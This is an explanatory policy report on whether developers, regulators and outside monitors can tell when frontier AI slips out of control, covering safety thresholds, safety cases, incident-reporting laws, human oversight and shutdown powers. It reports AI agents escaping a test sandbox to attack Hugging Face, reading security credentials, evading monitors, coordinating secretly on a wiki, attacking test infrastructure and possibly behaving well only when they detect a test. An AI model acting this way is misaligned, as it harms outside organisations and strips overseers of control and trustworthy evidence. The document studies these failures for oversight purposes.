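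Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rival companies to act, but it says this is harder when it is unclear whether the threshold has been reached. A company can restrict its own model because it is unsure, but its uncertainty gives competitors little reason to restrict theirs.

The approach works best when more testing can settle the doubt, as it did for Astra within a month. If models improve faster than the tests, the developer eventually cannot rule out danger in any new model. It then applies the same safeguards to all of them, and the threshold no longer helps it tell dangerous models from harmless ones.

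### Tests that stop working

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. When a model can do nearly every task in a test, its score depends on the few that remain. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench has the same weakness, because a far better hacker would also score 100 per cent.

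Tests of behaviour have a different weakness, because a model may behave better when it suspects a test. OpenAI gave its models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulation where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. Astra may be more obedient, as OpenAI believes, or it may have recognised that it was being tested.

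Developers can look for signs of suspicion in a model's written reasoning, but only if the reasoning is informative. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that omits it. In December 2026 OpenAI reported that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. If so, one of the main safeguards becomes less dependable as models approach the level of capability at which it is most needed.

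Bad results are easier to trust than good ones, because a model has little reason to fake misbehaviour. OpenAI acted on bad results when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

### A threshold its owner can rewrite

An AI company can amend its own safety policy, whereas a bank cannot amend the capital rule its regulator applies. Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, replaced this with a narrower promise. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and it does not commit to taking the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

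Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, sets out two cases in which the company must delay. Both concern a "highly capable" model, one that has passed the threshold for automating AI research.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
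- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Neither case covers a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in such a race, but does not promise to. The burden of proof has also moved. Anthropic used to add safeguards when it was unsure about its own model, but now the duty to delay does not apply if it is unsure about its competitors.

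Anthropic gives three main reasons for the change: its tests had left it in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. On the third point, it cites a RAND report that calls the highest standard of protection against model theft "currently not possible". It also argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. This is a reasonable argument against stopping alone, but every company in a race can make it, and no company will stop if they all accept it.

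*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by a member of Anthropic's staff, points out that the company could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. A critic in the comments replies that the old text was clearly presented as unconditional, and calls the change "massive". Both can be right, because readers who know that a company can amend a promise still don't know how likely it is to do so. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by a research centre on AI governance, says that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

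Smaller revisions can matter too. In May 2025, when Anthropic first activated a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3, it decided that these safeguards need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards. That may be correct, but when a company relaxes a requirement just as it falls due, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is correcting a mistake or avoiding the requirement.

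Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since February. One way to reach it now is for progress to run at twice its earlier rate, for reasons that plausibly include automation. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, ordinary progress is 9-fold and doubled progress is 81-fold. In July the company added that the threshold does not apply if AI greatly speeds up research while other sources of progress slow enough to keep the overall rate constant. It argues that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. But a constant overall rate could hide a growing dependence on AI, and progress could jump if the other sources recovered.

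OpenAI has kept similar freedom. AiNews quotes a clause that lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began to rewrite its framework in August, after Astra neared the Critical level. Some revision is unavoidable, because a test written in 2023 may be useless for a model built in 2026. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that the company set up to oversee its mission. Everyone involved belongs to the company or to a body it created.

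### Safety cases

Both companies now put less weight on whether a model has reached a level and more on whether its developer can defend the decision to continue. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used such arguments for years, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for AI developers.

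On 28 September 2026, days after another of its agents had evaded internet restrictions, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make it harder to construct a safety argument for AI than for aircraft or nuclear plants.

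Under the guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should try to break their own test environments, keep records that agents cannot alter, and avoid rewarding agents that cheat. They should also track how often models recognise a test, and set a rate at which further work must stop. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time, the run should pause automatically. That rule would not help with an alert like that of 27 June, which staff investigated and dismissed. The guidelines cover only training, although some of the same risks continue after release.

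A safety case breaks a broad claim into parts that people can check. To argue that agents in a test will not harm outsiders, a developer might claim that the agents cannot reach the internet, that a monitor would notice if they did, and that staff would then stop them in time. If these safeguards fail independently, in 1, 5 and 10 per cent of cases respectively, all three fail together in about one case in 20,000.

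The weak point is the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. In July, agents inside OpenAI's infrastructure read the credentials for its security sensors, so one break-in might have defeated both containment and monitoring. If a single event has even a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling all three safeguards, the total risk rises to about 1 in 950. Most of a good safety case therefore has to address what the safeguards have in common.

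### How much evidence is enough?

Behavioural tests alone can rarely support a strong claim. After *n* independent tests with no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that fewer than one run in a million ends in an escape, a developer would need about three million realistic tests without an escape. A high refusal rate is not always reassuring either. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick it, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the forbidden requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, a hacker who made 20 attempts would have an 83 per cent chance of getting past the refusals at least once. The hacker would then face OpenAI's other filters, so the safety argument must also include their failure rate.

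Engineers can support a stronger claim with safeguards that do not depend on the model's good behaviour. In November OpenAI wrote that the responsible approach for now is to train its most advanced models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training system. This tests the system's containment against the models' abilities rather than their intentions, though a model could still hold back on purpose.

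Anthropic warns that once AI systems do much of the research behind a safety case, reviewers should consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. It recommends very high standards of proof at that stage and suggests that third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi considers OpenAI's plan a great improvement if the company carries it out fully, but does not know whether it would be enough.

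On 1 December OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Each developer would have to prove that its safeguards are adequate before a model passes the next limit. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations.

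Perplexity can still measure progress after models have solved every problem in a hacking test. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code. For the first limit, OpenAI suggests that developers should mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. It left open who would enforce this.

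## Can governments and outside monitors tell when AI is beyond control?

A government cannot see what an AI company's agents are doing unless the company reports it or the agents leave traces outside the company. In July 2026, Hugging Face found an autonomous agent in its systems, but Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack. The public learned from OpenAI that the model was one of its own, and there is no sign that any government agency noticed the attack before Hugging Face did. Several laws now require AI companies to report such incidents, but they have large gaps.

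### Reporting laws in the United States

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. Every three months, the largest developers must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A violation can cost them up to $1 million.

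New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that all three laws define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the definition's four parts require actual harm. For example, a developer that loses control of a model has to report it under those parts only if somebody dies or is hurt. The fourth part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

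Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena concluded that the attack on Hugging Face arguably did not meet this definition. It was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or simply used every means available. The condition about tests was easier to meet, because the law excludes only tests whose purpose is to elicit the deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skills, not to provoke an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* nevertheless reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The risk of catastrophe was the hardest condition to meet, since the attack injured nobody and did little financial damage.

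METR and Redwood Research later found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. This finding strengthens the case for deception but has little bearing on whether the condition about catastrophe is met.

Under the definition, a developer also has to decide whether a model was deceptive, or whether an incident shows a higher risk of catastrophe, before it must report to the state. That is too early, because the state may need the report to find out. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards, whether or not anyone was harmed. This would produce many trivial reports, but current laws require little more than a date and a short summary, and companies could send the less urgent reports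 in periodic batches.

The reports do not go to the public, and California must allow only staff with a specific need to know to see those on internal use. Outsiders might also be unable to learn whether the state is enforcing the law. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the claim, and the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

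California may widen the duty. In August OpenAI asked the state to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, Fortune (2026) reported. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how companies should report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the recommendations, made in November, include wider incident reporting and independent testing at every stage of a model's development. Legislators would have to approve them.

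### Reporting in the European Union

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which enforces this part of the Act for the European Commission. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show they comply, requires a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Signatories must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases.

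The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model itself. It sent its first formal requests in late August. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

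Incidents at OpenAI show how the duty works in practice. OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. It filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry that its agents had targeted in May. Independent researchers revealed that case in September and claimed that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that it could not confirm the claim and that the agents had done harmless tasks.

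In the third case, agents passed messages on a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this too. Euractiv reports that OpenAI did not notify the AI Office, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Commission spokesperson who confirmed that a report had arrived but would not say when. Outsiders would need that date to judge whether OpenAI filed the report without undue delay.

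OpenAI treated the wiki as a case of misalignment rather than a security incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The Code allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category well, although it would have been an important warning because it showed that agents could reach the internet and coordinate with one another.

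On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had experienced and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that her staff received reports but lacked an overall view, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her staff had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, a problem that stricter reporting deadlines cannot solve.

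### Models that nobody outside can use

The largest gap is models that a company uses only internally. Arnold and Llerena expect these models to be more capable than released ones, and sometimes to run with fewer safeguards. A regulator that examined only released models would have missed the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance points out that the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had duties towards the AI Office. But Greenblatt estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity. If that is right, OpenAI's duties for that model cover little of what happened.

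The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly sealed test. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Some lawyers disagree. Even if the official is right, the AI Office gains authority over a test only after containment has failed, so it cannot check beforehand whether the test is safe to run.

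California's quarterly summaries cover internal use, but each company writes its own. A regulator could ask to inspect the transcripts instead, but dangerous runs may be very rare. Suppose six in 141,000 test runs involve an attack on a real organisation, roughly the proportion in Anthropic's first review of its own records. An inspector who reads 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have about a 4 per cent chance of seeing even one such attack.

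### Human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act relies on human overseers to notice trouble as it happens. The article does not apply yet, and it concerns "high-risk" systems, such as those that help choose whom to hire. Designers must make it possible for overseers to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, ignore its output and stop it. Overseers must also remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

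In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people cannot perform the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and shift blame from the agencies that adopt the algorithms to the staff who use them. He wanted agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before adopting an algorithm. His own evidence came mostly from older tools, such as scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

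More recent experiments support his doubts. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose job candidates with the help of a simulated AI system. People who worked alone or with an unbiased system chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, participants did too, in up to 90 per cent of cases.

Those participants were not professional recruiters, but professionals may do no better. For *The impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination*, published in 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested about 1,400 people who worked in human resources or banking in Germany and Italy. These professionals followed advice from a discriminatory system as often as advice from one designed to be fair.

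Training may not be enough either. In another 2025 experiment, Qazi and colleagues gave six medical cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Half saw correct suggestions from a language model for every case, and the other half saw suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and the second scored 73.3 per cent. The study was small, and some doctors evidently rejected the bad advice.

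All three experiments had people judge one case at a time, which is easier than supervising hundreds of agents. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, dispute the assumption that formally placing a person in the process secures accountability. They argue from theory, but an organisation can test the assumption on its own staff. A welfare office, for example, could plant known errors among an AI system's decisions and count how many its staff catch. Airports already test luggage screeners in a similar way, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of bags.

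### Detection from open sources

Outsiders can also look for the traces that agents leave in public. For *Signals in the Noise*, a study for the research organisation Arcadia Impact, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, nuclear non-proliferation and human rights investigations. The study covers two kinds of agent, one that escapes and acquires resources by itself, and one that an organisation deploys legitimately but that goes beyond what anyone intended. The researchers think the second kind needs attention sooner because it requires no new abilities. In December 2025, for instance, an Amazon coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

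Bollinger and colleagues identified 12 traces. They rated how feasible it is to monitor each one and how much it would help detection.

| Feasibility | High value | Medium value | Low value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | Transcripts shared by users; doing far more than a task requires, or using great skill for a trivial goal | Procurement and budget records; public code repositories; incident databases | |
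| **Medium** | Traffic to the companies that run models for others; plausible explanations that hide what a system is doing | Suppliers' security; typical features of agents' infrastructure; unusual chains of decisions | Continuous activity at an inhuman pace |
| **Low** | Unexpected connections or copying to other computers | | |

The interviewees were most confident in monitoring traffic to the companies that run models for others. An escaped agent that relies on a large model has to keep contacting the computers that run the model, and a few cloud companies own most of those computers. However, these companies also hold much of the evidence. The method would also have missed much of the July incident if, as seems likely, the agents and their models were both on OpenAI's own computers.

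Bollinger and colleagues claim that outsiders can monitor their three priority signs with existing open-source methods. But they rate the feasibility of monitoring one sign, an AI system's unexpected connections to other computers, as low unless a regulator provides access. They accept that open-source methods alone cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because the most revealing evidence, such as a company's internal logs, is private.

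When the study appeared in June 2026, its researchers knew of no confirmed incident to check their ratings against. The wiki and RubyGems cases have since provided a rough check. Outside researchers found both, which supports the claim that people without access to a company can discover misbehaving agents, although they found them months after the agents had started.

Bollinger and colleagues cite the Loss of Control Observatory as proof that the most promising trace is practical to collect. The project, run by the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, searches publicly shared conversations with AI systems for scheming, deception and similar behaviour. It has documented hundreds of incidents.

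Such a count can show that AI systems behave this way outside laboratories, but not how often. If five times as many people use agents and the same share of them post strange transcripts, the number of incidents will rise fivefold even though the agents behave as before. Users may also invent or misread what they post. And the method misses agents that have no user, such as those that attacked Hugging Face.

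Incident databases are easy to search, but they often record what is already public. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, has the same date as OpenAI's announcement. Such databases are more useful for finding patterns across many incidents than for raising an alarm about one.

### Loss of control without an incident

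None of these methods works well if people give up control gradually. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems take over these roles one at a time, people lose influence even if each step is voluntary and sensible. A government that raises most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, has less reason to care what its citizens want. Those companies can use their wealth to lobby for laws that speed up the change.

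Kulveit and colleagues propose watching long-term trends such as workers' share of national income, the share of popular culture that AI systems produce, and the complexity of legislation. All of these can change for reasons unrelated to AI. Workers' share of income was falling in many countries long before modern AI, and laws were already complex before anyone used a language model to draft them. No one knows what level of any indicator would mean that people had lost control.

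Some critics doubt that the process would go so far. When the paper appeared, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that he found this implausible if developers could make each AI system do what they intended at little extra cost, because people could then ask trustworthy AI systems to warn them and defend their interests. Kulveit and colleagues think competition could undermine this safeguard, because a company or country that keeps people in charge may lose to one that does not. Experiments on a single AI system cannot settle the disagreement, because it is about how societies would respond.

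The same process is easier to detect inside one organisation. Bollinger and colleagues found that as agents prove useful, people review their work less critically, lose track of what they have done, and hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. They suggest monitoring how people respond to an agent as well as what the agent does. Repeating the planted-error test every year would also help. If staff caught 45 of 50 errors in the first year and 15 of 50 in the fifth, the organisation would know that oversight had weakened, even though no single decision had caused the change.

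### Can a regulator recognise its own limits?

A regulator may lack the authority or the expertise to judge whether AI is under control. Even a written limit on authority can be unclear, as the dispute over testing shows. Until a court decides, the office cannot be sure whether its authority covers an escaped research model.

The AI Office can consult a panel of scientists that includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. Virkkunen convened the panel in October to discuss the incidents. Such advice helps most when officials already know what to ask. Engin and colleagues warn that a government's authority can be "formally asserted and practically unverifiable". A regulator can order a company to be transparent and still be unable to tell whether it has obeyed. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often this happens.

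*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of overseeing AI or similar technology. At one end is COMPAS, a statistical tool that helps American judges estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker keeps the method secret, but anyone with statistical training could assess it if a court ordered disclosure. At the other end are the most advanced models, some of which detect tests and change their behaviour. Even full access to such a model may not reveal how it would behave outside the test. If Rost is right, a regulator that keeps demanding more documents may wrongly think its oversight of these models is improving.

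The comparison is more useful for generating hypotheses than for drawing conclusions. Rost designed the criteria, chose the cases and assigned all 36 ratings himself. The most capable systems in his sample also have some of the weakest oversight institutions, so he cannot tell whether capability or weak oversight causes the strain. His ratings do suggest that strong institutions help. He rates accountability for AI medical devices in the United States as strong, because the Food and Drug Administration reviews evidence before approval, collects reports of harm and can order recalls. But most of the roughly 1,250 devices it had authorised by early 2025 did one narrow task, and none used generative AI.

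A companion paper, Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), argues that political theory assumes overseers can evaluate what they oversee. Courts, legislatures and the public can normally check an institution in different ways. Rost argues that these checks weaken together if none of these overseers can follow a superintelligent system's reasoning, because every check depends on that ability.

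People do govern some things they cannot understand. A mayor can tell that a bridge has collapsed without understanding the engineer's calculations. But she must be able to see and judge the results in time, and a clever system might hide bad results or produce them only years later. Rost presents the paper as an analysis of a possible future, so it does not show that today's regulators have reached this limit.

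A regulator could test its own competence by examining a model with a flaw that only the developer knows about. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test at Anthropic. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the aim. The fourth, which could use the model but not see its internal workings or training data, did not. Four teams and one flaw are not much evidence, but a regulator that failed such a test would at least learn that it needed more access or better staff.

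### Emergency powers

California cannot currently order a company to halt an AI model, but its November recommendations would let it do so. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need strong evidence that a catastrophe was about to happen, or that people were in serious danger of losing control of the model. The order would take effect immediately, and the company could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and lift the order once the danger had passed.

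This power would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody at OpenAI had recognised the attack before 20 July. The state could have acted before then only if someone had told it about the earlier warnings. The power might have been useful afterwards, because OpenAI did not find and shut down the last version of the models involved until 29 July.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) plans for much worse emergencies, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If an AI system is deliberately working against people, he recommends that authorities escalate step by step, from isolating some computers to shutting down networks. In the most extreme case, they would cut off electricity and accept catastrophic harm to avoid human extinction. If people lose control by accident, for instance because many AI systems interact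 too fast for people to follow, he prefers automatic circuit breakers like those that suspend trading on stock exchanges.

Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework, arguing that the response should still work when they work poorly. It is doubtful that a circuit breaker would. American stock exchanges suspend trading when a leading share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, which they can measure every second. No comparable number exists for control over AI. Officials would also have to decide whether a loss of control was deliberate or accidental before choosing between his two approaches. The July agents are hard to classify because they evaded security checks and shared stolen credentials, but mainly to pass a test.

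A false alarm could also be deadly, because a national power cut could kill people in hospitals. A government would therefore need strong evidence before ordering the cut, and might wait too long.

Some of Gruetzemacher's other proposals depend less on detection. He recommends preparing food and medicine supplies for a long shutdown, which would also make leaders more willing to order one. He also suggests building machines that accept certain commands only with a cryptographic key. If people keep the key secure, the machine will reject those commands from an AI system even when nobody has noticed that the system is out of control.
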